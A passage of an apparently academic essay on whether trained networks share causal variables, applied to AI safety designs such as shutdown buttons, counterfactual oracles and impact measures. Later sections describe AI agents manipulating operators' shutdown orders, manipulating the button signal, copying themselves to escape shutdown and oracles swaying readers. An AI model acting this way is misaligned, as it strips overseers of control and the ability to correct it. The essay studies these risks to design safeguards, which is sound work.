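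Completeness is hard to establish in practice. The exceptions Beckers mentions are systems people have built, such as computer programs (including AI systems) and manufacturing processes. Designers are more likely to get a precise answer about a randomising device they made than about a person who uses it.

### What robust agents must learn

A defender of the transfer premise can answer that a capable agent won't rely on a variable as crude as total cholesterol, because keeping patients healthy under all sorts of diets and drugs requires knowing what LDL and HDL each do. If competence requires the right causal model, all sufficiently competent agents will have the same one.

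Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Their agent makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Local interventions may first change the environment. Each one changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as fixing it at 3 or adding 1 to it. Interventions can also be mixed, with one chosen at random, and the agent is told which mixture applies. If it makes the best decision under every mixture, its decisions reveal the causal relations and probabilities of all the variables that influence its payoff.

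In a simple example, an agent bets on whether a hidden variable Y is 0 or 1, and wins only if it is right. We want to find the probability that Y = 1 after someone sets another variable, X, to 0. We tell the agent that with probability q someone has set X to 0, and that otherwise someone has set Y to 0. If the probability we want is 0.8, the overall probability that Y = 1 is 0.8q, so the agent should bet on 1 only if q is above 0.625. We can vary q to find where the agent changes its bet, then calculate the probability we want as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If we repeat this with X set to 1 and get a different probability, we know that X affects Y.

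Real agents make mistakes, and a second theorem covers agents whose expected payoff is within δ of the best possible under every mixture. Their decisions determine an approximate causal model, with an error that grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. This model may omit weak causal links. In simulations with 1,000 random environments, Richens and Everitt recovered approximate models from such agents' decisions and measured how the errors depended on δ.

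The theorems need several assumptions:

- There is a fixed set of environment variables, which includes every common cause of two or more of them. The agent doesn't have to observe them all.
- The agent's decision does not influence any environment variable that affects its payoff. Richens and Everitt expect that one could remove this assumption, which they made to simplify the proofs.
- No single decision rule is best in every possible environment.
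- The probabilities and payoffs aren't finely tuned so that a causal link has no effect on the best decision.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that pursue many goals in a single environment. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent observes fully. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The agent must succeed at each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. We can then estimate the probability p of moving from one state to another after a given action by offering the agent choices between incompatible goals and observing which one it pursues. The error is at most √(2p(1 − p)/((n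 − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if p = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.1, and with goals of 5,001 steps it is at most about 0.01. Agents that care only about the next state are an exception, because they can act perfectly without their choices revealing anything about these probabilities. Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as they learned to achieve longer goals.

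| | Theorem about interventions (2024) | Theorem about goals (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Given in advance | The environment variables, with all their common causes | The full set of states |
| Agent must do well | Under every mixture of local interventions | At long sequences of goals |
| Behaviour reveals | Causal links and probabilities | Probability of each next state after each action |
| Interventional questions | All those about variables that influence the payoff | Those about the agent's own actions |
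| Counterfactual questions | Not covered | Need further assumptions about structure |

### How far the theorems support transfer

These results answer part of the cholesterol problem. If LDL and HDL are both among the environment variables, two agents that cope with every intervention on them must agree about the effects of high LDL with low HDL and of the reverse. Only the instruction "set the total to 1" remains ambiguous, and the designers can remove that ambiguity by specifying both levels, without changing the agents' models.

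But the theorems start from a given list of variables, and refinement can change the list. Richens and Everitt mention changes to the set of environment variables as an example of a shift that interventions don't naturally represent. If the list contains total cholesterol but neither of its parts, the theorems don't apply, because setting the total has no definite effect for the agents to learn. So the result shows that robust agents will agree about the causal relations among variables whose interventions are already well defined, but not which variables capable agents will share.

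The second theorem recovers less causal information. Richens and colleagues point out that if two parts of a state change simultaneously, the probabilities of moving between states usually don't determine which part affects the other. The theorem also doesn't cover environments the agent only partly observes, so it guarantees nothing about hidden variables such as the state of a sealed device.

Neither theorem covers counterfactuals. The causal models that Richens and Everitt recover contain the probabilities of each variable given its causes, but not the functions that determine how an individual would respond. Models A and C share these probabilities but give different counterfactuals, so two perfectly robust agents could differ in the same way.

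This limit matters much less for Armstrong's random event X, because the question about X = 0 is in effect an interventional one, which the first theorem covers. That theorem also handles rare events better than a measure of average error can, because it requires the agent to do well when somebody sets X to 0. A bad model of that case therefore counts fully against the agent, however rarely X = 0 occurs on its own. The theorem about goals doesn't limit errors on rare events in this way. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, it allows an error of about 0.0002 in the probability of a one-in-a-million transition, about 200 times the probability itself.

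The first theorem's protection depends on how robust the agent is, and an agent can be capable in ordinary conditions without being robust. Richens and Everitt show that an agent can adapt this well only if its training data and built-in assumptions are enough to identify the causal relations. If nothing in its training distinguishes two accounts of what follows from X = 0, a more powerful learner cannot tell them apart either.

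Both theorems concern information that an outsider could extract from an agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues caution that their result does not show how the agent uses this information, or whether it plans with it. An AI that follows a counterfactual instruction has to evaluate the counterfactual in its own model, whose variables may differ from those in the model we extract. A network trained only to predict planetary orbits needn't satisfy the conditions of either theorem, so we have to look inside such networks to learn which variables they use.

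## How far trained networks agree on their variables

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Nobody assigns a meaning to any single number, so the network's variables are not labelled. Researchers can compare the whole representations of two networks to see whether the networks organise the same inputs in similar ways, or they can pick one variable, such as the force on a planet, and check whether a network computes it. Most of the evidence on convergence comes from the first method.

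### Shared neighbours and overall geometry

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks differ in design, training objective and kind of data. Their best-known evidence used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The more capable a language model was, the more its representations of the captions were arranged like a vision network's representations of the pictures.

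Researchers compare networks by the relations between items, because each network has its own coordinates and the raw numbers are not comparable. For the shared-neighbour score, they find the ten pictures whose representations are closest to a given picture's, and the ten captions whose representations are closest to its caption's. They count the picture-caption pairs that appear on both lists, divide by ten, and average over all the pictures. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, so the two share between one and two neighbours out of ten on average. Chance alone would give about 0.01.

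Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the similarities between all pairs of items in one network match those in another. Unlike the shared-neighbour score, it depends on distances, including those between items that are far apart.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that size can raise such scores even when two networks have nothing in common. A wider network uses more numbers per item, which increases accidental resemblance under CKA. A deeper network has more layers, which gives more chances of a lucky match because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers.

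To correct for both effects, they shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, found the best match again, and repeated this many times. The score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed becomes the new zero, while perfect similarity stays at 1. If that cutoff is 0.3, a raw score of 0.4 becomes (0.4 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between capability and the shared-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to which, but found little evidence of convergence on overall geometry.

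You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison changes two things at once, because the shared-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore built a score that is global but ignores distances. For each network, they connected all 1,024 items in a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of 1,023 links with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. After calibration, this score also rose with capability, and it ranked the 204 pairs in nearly the same order as the shared-neighbour score did (rank correlation 0.968).

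They then weighted each shared link or neighbour by how closely the two networks agreed on the distance. If the rescaled distances are d₁ and d₂, the weight is exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)|/τ), so a smaller τ penalises disagreement more. When the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01.

| Strictness | Shared-neighbour score that remains | Spanning-tree score that remains |
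|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this loss is automatic, because a stricter weight can only lower the score. The rise with capability also flattened at both scales, which is more telling. For a yes-or-no variable, though, poor agreement on how far apart situations are may not matter much, because two agents mainly need to agree on which situations count as "the button is down".

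Both global results are now in doubt. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links make up about 88% of those shared by the vision and language trees, so the spanning-tree score mostly reflects agreement on nearest neighbours. The other links match more often than chance in nearly all model pairs, but their agreement shows no clear trend with model size.

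Shi and colleagues also question the calibration that removed the CKA trend. A layer that effectively uses more dimensions gets a higher CKA score from shuffled data, so one such layer can set the threshold for the whole network even if the best real match is in another layer. In the LLaMA family of language models, calibration changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its direction in all four families they studied. But in one family, a different standard way of rescaling the numbers changed the trend from 0.70 to −1.00. A trend that depends so heavily on such choices is weak evidence, so whether networks converge on overall geometry remains an open question.

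### Coarse categories and fine distinctions

A set of 1,024 pictures is sparse. If it contains only two cars, they will probably be neighbours in both networks, however differently the networks represent cars. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set of possible neighbours to 15 million, and the score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a set this dense, a car's nearest neighbour in the vision network may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it may be a caption about the same make of car. Agreement stayed stable only if the list of neighbours grew with the set, to 1% of all items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks share coarse categories but organise the details within each category differently.

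Shi and colleagues reply that the ten nearest items are closer in a larger set, which makes the same score a finer test and explains at least part of the fall. They are right, but networks with the same variables should pass finer tests too. In Shi and colleagues' own experiment, the typical score for a vision network and a language model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew from 256 photographs to 16,384. The score hardly changed for pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting point.

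Safety designs often need fine distinctions, such as whether someone pressed a button or it jammed. Two networks could agree on the coarse category that includes both cases without agreeing on the difference between them. Greater capability alone may not resolve this, since Koepke and colleagues found that the rise in agreement levels off for more recent language models.

### Agreement that comes from the design or the training

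Agreement between networks supports persistence mainly if it comes from the environment and not from similarities between the networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) tested this by comparing trained language models with networks that had random, untrained weights, a control that many studies omit. The trained models, which had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, had less similar representations than the untrained networks. Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so some of the similarity must come from their shared design, from receiving the same inputs, or from the accidental resemblance that Gröger and colleagues describe. The trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

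Shi and colleagues isolated the effect of training in a much simpler network, which compresses its input with a matrix E and reconstructs it with a matrix W. Only the product WE affects the reconstruction. For any invertible matrix V, replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹ stretches the representation without changing the output, so no amount of data can favour one stretch over another.

The experiments confirmed this. With plain gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours or distances within the tolerance set in advance, however much data they had. When training also penalised large weights, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples onwards. The environment was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the training procedure.

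A defender of natural abstractions can fairly answer that the unpenalised runs still contained the same information, because stretching a representation is reversible. Two networks may therefore share a variable even when their similarity score is low. Nor is a high score enough to show that a shared variable comes from the structure of the world.

### Familiar and unfamiliar matter

Physics and chemistry should be good places to look for natural abstractions, since atoms follow the same laws in every dataset. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares how 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins represent structures from five datasets in their last hidden layers. Some of the models take the positions of atoms in space, others take a molecule written as a string of characters or a protein's sequence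 of amino acids, and a few are general language models.

The results support convergence on familiar structures. For small molecules, models that take strings and models that take atomic positions had more similar representations than vision and language networks have for pictures and captions. The better a model predicted a material's energy, the more its representation resembled that of the best model. The representations also varied along only about five dimensions for small molecules and about ten for a more varied set of materials. We would expect this if matter has low-dimensional summaries.

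One exception was MACE-OFF, which predicted the energies of small molecules well but with a representation unlike those of the other strong models. It did worse than one of them on a broader set of molecules, so a defender of natural abstractions could argue that its variables were worse as well as different. But its performance on the original task gave no sign that its representation was different.

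The next test used large molecules from the OMol25 dataset, which are very different from the materials that most of the atomic-position models had trained on. Nearly all the models performed poorly, yet their representations contained almost identical information. The representations kept only a few features and lost others that matter for large, complex molecules. Models with the same architecture were most alike on these molecules, whereas models with the same training data had been most alike on familiar materials.

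Counterfactuals often describe unfamiliar situations. In Armstrong's method, an AI plans for an event that almost never happens, and a designer may ask what would happen if a machine that has always run were switched off. Two world models can agree closely on everyday cases and still be unreliable in unfamiliar ones. If they agree on those too, they may both be leaving out the same important details, or agree only because they share an architecture.

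Edamadaka and colleagues recommend more varied training data, which would make more situations familiar. This should help with counterfactuals that resemble something in the data. It helps less when an agent acts in new ways, because its actions keep creating situations the data did not cover.

### A network that predicts orbits without the right force law

Planets provide a sharper test, because we know which variables to look for. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where the planet will be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. We can also use the force to work out what happens in situations Kepler never observed.

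Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the same step. They proceeded as follows:

1. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals, as sequences of 1,000 observations.
2. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens, the units into which they had divided the data.
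3. They tested it on new solar systems. It explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.
4. They trained it further on a small number of correct forces and had it predict the rest. For our own solar system, its predictions were poor.
5. They repeated this with the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions from the masses and the distance.

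The search never found Newton's law and instead gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search itself was not at fault.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network represented the planets' states correctly and had trouble only with forces. They trained it on 100 artificial tasks, each with an answer that was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for similar ones. It behaved as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

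Researchers found a related pattern in the board game Othello, where players place discs and flip their opponent's. Networks trained on sequences of moves nearly always proposed legal moves. When trained further to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal next moves as the real one. The networks had apparently grouped together boards with the same legal moves. This grouping is enough to propose a legal next move, but it would probably fail if someone flipped a disc by hand, because later moves depend on the whole board.

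### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the first network had failed and traced part of the failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin a random starting representation, so the network started with no information about which bins were adjacent. Even after training, a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds in the network's internal map.

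Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. Small errors then accumulated and sent the predicted planet into the Sun or off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the networks to recover from imperfect inputs. The networks then predicted well, but those that could use a long history still didn't represent the force precisely.

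The decisive change was to the context length, the number of past positions the network can use. In Newton's mechanics, two positions are enough if the time step Δt is short, because together they give the planet's position and velocity. The next position is approximately 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt².

To see which variables a network had learned, the researchers looked for linear probes, which are weighted sums of the network's internal numbers that reproduce a known quantity. A score of 1 means the sum reproduces the quantity perfectly.

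| Context length | Force on the planet | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Although the two networks had the same kind of architecture and the same data, the one with a short memory represented the force and the one with a long memory represented the ellipse. The ellipse network also predicted better, because fitting a curve to many noisy points is more robust than working from two.

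This is a problem for the argument that two universal pressures, to predict well and to save memory, are enough to make learners converge, because in this experiment the two pressures favour different variables. A learner should use ellipses when accuracy matters most and forces when it has very little memory.

However, the two sets of variables are interchangeable for an undisturbed planet. Its position and velocity at any moment determine its ellipse, and the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine its velocity, given the direction of travel. We can even treat the ellipse and the timing together as a natural latent over the first and second halves of the planet's path. Either half determines this latent, and once we know it, neither half gives further information about the other. We can also compute it from the force network's variables, as Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires.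 The question is whether the two sets of variables also give the same counterfactuals.

### What if something had pushed the planet midway?

The following is an inference from the variables the probes found, not an experimental result. In units where the Sun's pull on the planet is 1/r², a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves at speed 1 and completes an orbit in 2π, or about 6.28, units of time. Suppose that after 50 recorded positions, something had pushed the planet forwards and raised its speed to 1.1.

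Newton's laws determine the new orbit. The planet's energy per unit of mass becomes 1.1²/2 − 1 = −0.395, so half the length of its new ellipse is 1/(2 × 0.395), or about 1.266. Its closest distance to the Sun is still 1, because it starts the new orbit there, and its farthest is 2 × 1.266 − 1, or about 1.53. The new orbit takes about 8.95 units of time.

A network that uses forces needs only the last two positions. Given the position at the moment of the push and the next one on the new path, it can work out the new speed, calculate the force, and follow the new ellipse out to a distance of 1.53.

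A network that fits ellipses still has 50 positions on the old circle in its input. The old and new orbits touch at only one point, so no single ellipse fits both. Just after the push, the old positions greatly outnumber the new ones, and the network will probably continue something close to the circle. It would predict a farthest distance of about 1 instead of 1.53. Positions in Liu and colleagues' data are 0.2 units of time apart, so an input of 100 positions would contain only positions on the new orbit after 20 units of time, when the planet has gone around it slightly more than twice.

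The two networks make the same predictions for every undisturbed orbit but different predictions for a push that changes the planet's speed, because they differ in which variable is the cause. In the ellipse network, the ellipse determines the speed, so the push doesn't change the ellipse and the planet returns to its old path at the next step. In the force network, the position and velocity determine the ellipse, so the push changes the ellipse permanently.

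Liu and colleagues trained their networks on many ellipses of the new orbit's size and shape, but never on a planet that changed from one ellipse to another. We could repair the ellipse network's answer by deleting the old positions from its input, but we would only know to delete them if we knew that a push replaces the ellipse.

A probe can show that the force network represents a quantity, but not that the network uses it to predict. Also, the Sun's mass was the same in every training example, so representing it would not have improved either network's predictions. Even a network that uses forces would probably be wrong about what would have happened had the Sun been twice as heavy.

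Liu and colleagues speculate that a network must learn mechanisms rather than curves to handle radically new cases. This supports a limited version of the transfer premise, that two networks using forces would agree about the push. But training for accurate prediction did not produce networks that use forces, and the researchers had to restrict the context to get one. They also knew in advance to look for the force, and designers will not always know which variables to look for.

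### Concepts shared with people

The multi-resolution image classifiers mentioned earlier are a test of whether a network's concepts still match ours when someone searches for differences. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suspected that people's concepts are more robust because our eyes move constantly and we see each object at many distances and degrees of blur.

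To imitate this, they turned each 32 × 32 picture into four versions with resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, added noise and small shifts, and had the network classify all four together. They also noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the activations in its middle layers still mostly indicate a dog. They therefore combined the predictions of several layers so that no single layer could dominate. On a standard test with ten categories, where an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, the classifier was right about 72% of the time.

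The robustness turned out to be much weaker than this. Most attacks work by following the slope of the classifier's output towards a wrong answer. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), the classifier hid this slope, so the standard attacks missed errors. Larger attacks still change the pictures in ways that make sense to people. But a network that produces such changes under one kind of probe can still show concepts that differ from ours under another.

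Agreement looks stronger on ordinary cases. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes work by Du and colleagues, who analysed 4.7 million judgements by people and two AI models about which of several objects was the odd one out. The judgements covered 1,854 objects, and for each group the researchers derived 66 dimensions that account for its judgements. The AI models' dimensions were easy to interpret, for instance as "animal-related", and aligned strongly with the human ones.

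A more recent comparison, *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), used ratings on ten aspects of meaning. Four newer language models matched human ratings better than GPT-3.5 did, and larger models tended to match better, although size accounted for only about 16% of the variation. Since these models learned from human text, the agreement is weak evidence that the structure of the world leads learners to our concepts. It is still useful to designers because it suggests that current models have something close to many everyday human categories, though it doesn't show how the models treat borderline cases.

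### What similarity scores leave out

A similarity score compares whole representations, so it provides very little information about any one variable. Suppose that two networks represent the same 99 independent yes-or-no features of a scene with equal weight, each true half the time, and that only one of them also represents whether the button is down. Over many scenes, their CKA score is √(99/100), or about 0.995, although one network lacks the button variable. If each network instead represents 100 such features and the button variable is the only one they share, the score is about 0.01, even though both have the variable that the designers need.

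We also can't tell from a score what a shared feature represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this with the disjunction problem in philosophy. If something in an animal's head responds to horses, and also to cows on a dark night, it could represent horses, with occasional mistakes, or horses-or-cows. Likewise, two networks could get a perfect score even if one tracked the sealed device's magnetic state and the other tracked its log entry.

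Researchers compute these scores from how networks respond to the inputs they are given. The scores therefore belong to the lowest layer of the causal hierarchy and cannot determine what either network would predict if someone set a variable from outside. Two networks could represent every undisturbed orbit identically and still predict different paths after a push.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, compared the representations and planning performance of world models trained to predict the results of actions in five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze or pushing a block. The models used different vision networks. As training went on, the models with transformer vision networks became more alike in most tasks, but a model with a ResNet, an older type of vision network, did not converge with them. The ResNet model was usually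 worse at planning, which might explain the difference. But in the maze, its representation was still the least similar even though it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer-based models.

Li and colleagues also joined layers from one trained model to layers from another, with a small trained adapter in between. For several pairs of good models, the combination could still plan with limited loss. This is better evidence than a similarity score, because the second model has to use what the first one represents. But the adapter learns to translate for particular tasks, so success shows only that the models share what those tasks require. To test whether two networks respond alike to an intervention on V, researchers would have to locate V in each network, set its value, and compare the resulting predictions, including for settings absent from the training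 data.

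## Buttons, unread messages, inactive agents and harm as counterfactual variables

According to the coverage premise, the variables that safety designs need are among those that capable learners share and keep. Human preferences are probably the hardest case, but many designs rely on simpler variables. We can ask three questions about each one:

- Do many separate parts of the world carry its value? If they do, the variable is redundant, and a refined model that explains what those parts have in common will determine it.
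- Does setting it have one meaning? By the abstract invariance condition, every way of giving it a particular value must have the same effect on the outcome the designers care about.
- Does the design need an answer for situations that hardly ever occur? A translation with a small average error can be useless there.

| Variable | Do many parts carry it? | Does setting it have one meaning? | Does the design need rare cases? |
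|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded random bit | Yes, if designers make copies | Yes | Designers choose how rare |
| Pressed button | Yes | For the button, but not for how people react | Often, though drills help |
| Erased message | Yes for the erasure, no for "nobody read it" | Mostly | Designers choose how rare |
| Inactive agent | Only for simple machines | Only if designers say what replaces the agent | Yes, for long inactivity |
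| Harmed person | Yes for the injury, no for the comparison | Only if designers supply a default | Yes, for the worst harms |

### A recorded random bit

Armstrong's random event is one of the indifference methods, which Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate with a robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands to adults at the door and later serves drinks. Half of the guests are adults, and a guest's appearance correctly indicates their age two times in three. After the robot's decision, a human randomly checks 1% of guests, corrects any mistake and deducts a point from the robot for it. At the bar, the robot gains a point for serving a guest with a wristband and loses a point for serving one without.

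A guest who looks too young is underage with probability 2/3. By giving this guest a wristband, the robot loses an expected 1/150 of a point in fines and gains nearly a whole point at the bar, so it gives wristbands to everyone. One remedy is to make the reward for drinks depend on the random check. The robot now gains a point for serving a guest if a human checked that guest and found an adult, loses a point if the human found a minor, and otherwise gets no points. Wristbands no longer affect this reward, because they change neither a guest's age nor the chance of a check. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

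An event is unriggable if its probability, given anything the agent has observed so far, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Whether an event is unriggable depends on the world model, and two events that the model doesn't distinguish have the same formal definition. In the bar model, "the robot served a drink" and "the guest got a drink" are one event because guests can only get drinks from the robot. If the robot refines its model to include guests who help themselves, the event splits in two, and the event's old definition doesn't determine which of them the reward refers to.

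A recorded random bit is about the best protection designers have against such splits. They can make the bit redundant by storing it on several devices that the agent cannot write to. Setting the bit has a clear meaning because a physical process produces both values. The designers also choose how often each value occurs, and a value that occurs 1% of the time is frequent enough for people to see what follows. Tampering could still make the copies disagree, but the designers can decide in advance what the system does in that case.

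### A pressed shutdown button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) says that designers want an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press, even when they must give something up to do so.

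Wentworth and Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024) tries to avoid this with an intervention on the button. Their AI acts once before the button is pressed or left unpressed, and once after. It contains two subagents that must agree on every action; otherwise, the AI takes a default action. The task subagent pursues the ordinary goal and maximises its expected utility given do(button = unpressed). The shutdown subagent wants the AI to shut down and maximises its expected utility given do(button = pressed).

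Each subagent acts as if the button will certainly end up in its favour. They therefore agree that the one whose assumption proves correct will control the second action. Neither gains from influencing the button, since each treats the button's state as independent of everything else. The shutdown subagent also vetoes the creation of new AIs that would resist shutdown. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident in the claim that the AI will never manipulate the button, because bets with outside agents might give it a reason to.

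A commenter's objection shows why the design needs an intervention. Suppose the AI has a one-in-three chance of winning a lottery that gives it control of the button. Winning is worth 6 to the task subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. If the AI loses, both get 0, and the button is equally likely to be pressed or unpressed.

If the subagents treated their assumptions as evidence, they would both want to leave the button up after a win. The task subagent's average over the unpressed cases would then be 3, and the shutdown subagent's average over the pressed cases would be 0. If they pressed the button after a win, these averages would be 0 and −3. If they instead treat their assumptions as interventions, the state of the button is no evidence about the lottery, so they expect 2 and −2 whichever plan they choose, and neither has a reason to manipulate the button.

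Wentworth and Lorell list changes of ontology among the problems they do not try to solve. The subagents have to agree on what a pressed button looks like, or they can't settle their bets. Their notion must also match the operators', and their counterfactual must change the button in the way the designers intend. These conditions must keep holding as the subagents learn more, so the proposal depends on the persistence and transfer premises.

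The button is a good candidate for a natural abstraction, because its position, the electrical contact, a warning light, a camera and the memories of people in the room all carry its state. The designers still have to choose among these variables, because ones that match in ordinary use can lead to very different behaviour. Another exchange about *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* gives an example. A commenter worried that the AI would manipulate the signal that carries the button's state to its software. The reply was that if the counterfactual is about the button, both subagents want an accurate signal, because each expects the button to be in its favour. But the commenter pointed out that if the counterfactual is about the signal, the AI might copy itself without the part that transmits the signal, since both subagents expect the signal to arrive anyway. The button would then have no effect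 on the copies.

Operators can press the button more often by holding drills. This gives the AI more data about what a press does, although a drill may not teach it much about a real emergency.

### When the operators' order differs from the button

"The button is down" may keep its meaning through every refinement while "the operators ordered a shutdown" does not. An operator can press the button by accident, or leave it alone because the AI has misled them. In an example from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), a person prefers shutdown half the time and asks for it exactly when they prefer it, unless the AI has manipulated them. The AI gets a small extra reward for manipulating them.

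They test two indifference methods on this example. With utility indifference, the AI receives compensation for a shutdown and plans its earlier actions as if no shutdown order will come, so it may let shutdown equipment decay or build other AIs that resist shutdown. Causal indifference avoids these problems by having the AI plan for both do(order) and do(no order). Everitt commented that Wentworth and Lorell's proposal seemed closely related to this method.

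Under both methods, the AI manipulates the person and then obeys whatever order it gets. The person's expected utility is −1/4, whereas a shutdown would have given 0. The AI has no incentive to change the order, but it also has none to avoid changing it as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Setting the order from outside removes this damage from the AI's calculations.

The consequences of an unpressed button also depend on how people react, as in Christiano's objection to Armstrong. If an operator pushes the button in an emergency and it stays up, they might push harder, cut the power or run away, and the task subagent's best plan differs in each case. Two AIs could agree about everything physical in the room and still disagree about what would happen next because they model the operator differently.

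### An erased message

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. It could still influence the world through its answers, for example by predicting that a company will fail and so frightening away its investors. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer, o, to a question about some quantity F, such as a share price in three months.
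2. With a small probability, a device erases the answer before anyone reads it. An automatic system then waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle by a rule such as −(F − o)².
3. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing from answers that manipulate readers. The best answer under this rule is the expected value of F given that an erasure occurs.

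Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Unread predictions had no effect. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread answers but not on read ones. If people read a perfect prediction of what a company would otherwise have made, the company makes 30% more than predicted, which is an error of 7.5 for a company that would have made 25. The design therefore answers a slightly different question from the one people usually have, as Armstrong's random event does.

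An erasure is almost as good a variable as a recorded bit, because a device produces it at random and can record it in several places. "Nobody read the answer" is a much worse variable. If ten people had access to the screen, learning that one of them didn't read the answer reveals little about the other nine. No single part of the world shows that nobody read it, so the variable is not redundant. A refined model might also count another AI that processed the log as a reader.

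The two variables can differ even when the device works perfectly. Suppose people ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle can foresee this, so it may predict a world in which people read and act on the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again, which means the erasure has a single meaning only if people follow rules about what to do next.

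Erasures also have to be reasonably common, because the oracle learns only from erased answers. At one erasure per thousand questions, 10,000 training examples require about 10 million questions. When an answer is erased, people must still do whatever their question assumes. If they ask whether a treatment will work, they have to test it even though they never see the oracle's answer.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which erasures happen only in the world the oracle plans for, never in reality. No answers are lost, but this version gives up the main advantage of a physical device, which is that real erasures settle what the word "erasure" refers to. Its meaning instead depends entirely on how the oracle's model represents an erasure.

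### An inactive agent

Impact measures discourage an AI from changing the world more than its task requires. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the usual form as the task reward minus λ × d, where d is the distance between the actual state of the world and a baseline state, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Most baselines are counterfactuals about the AI doing nothing, but there are several versions:

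| Baseline | The state for comparison | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the AI began | The AI prevents natural changes |
| Inaction | The world if the AI had never acted | The AI undoes its own good work |
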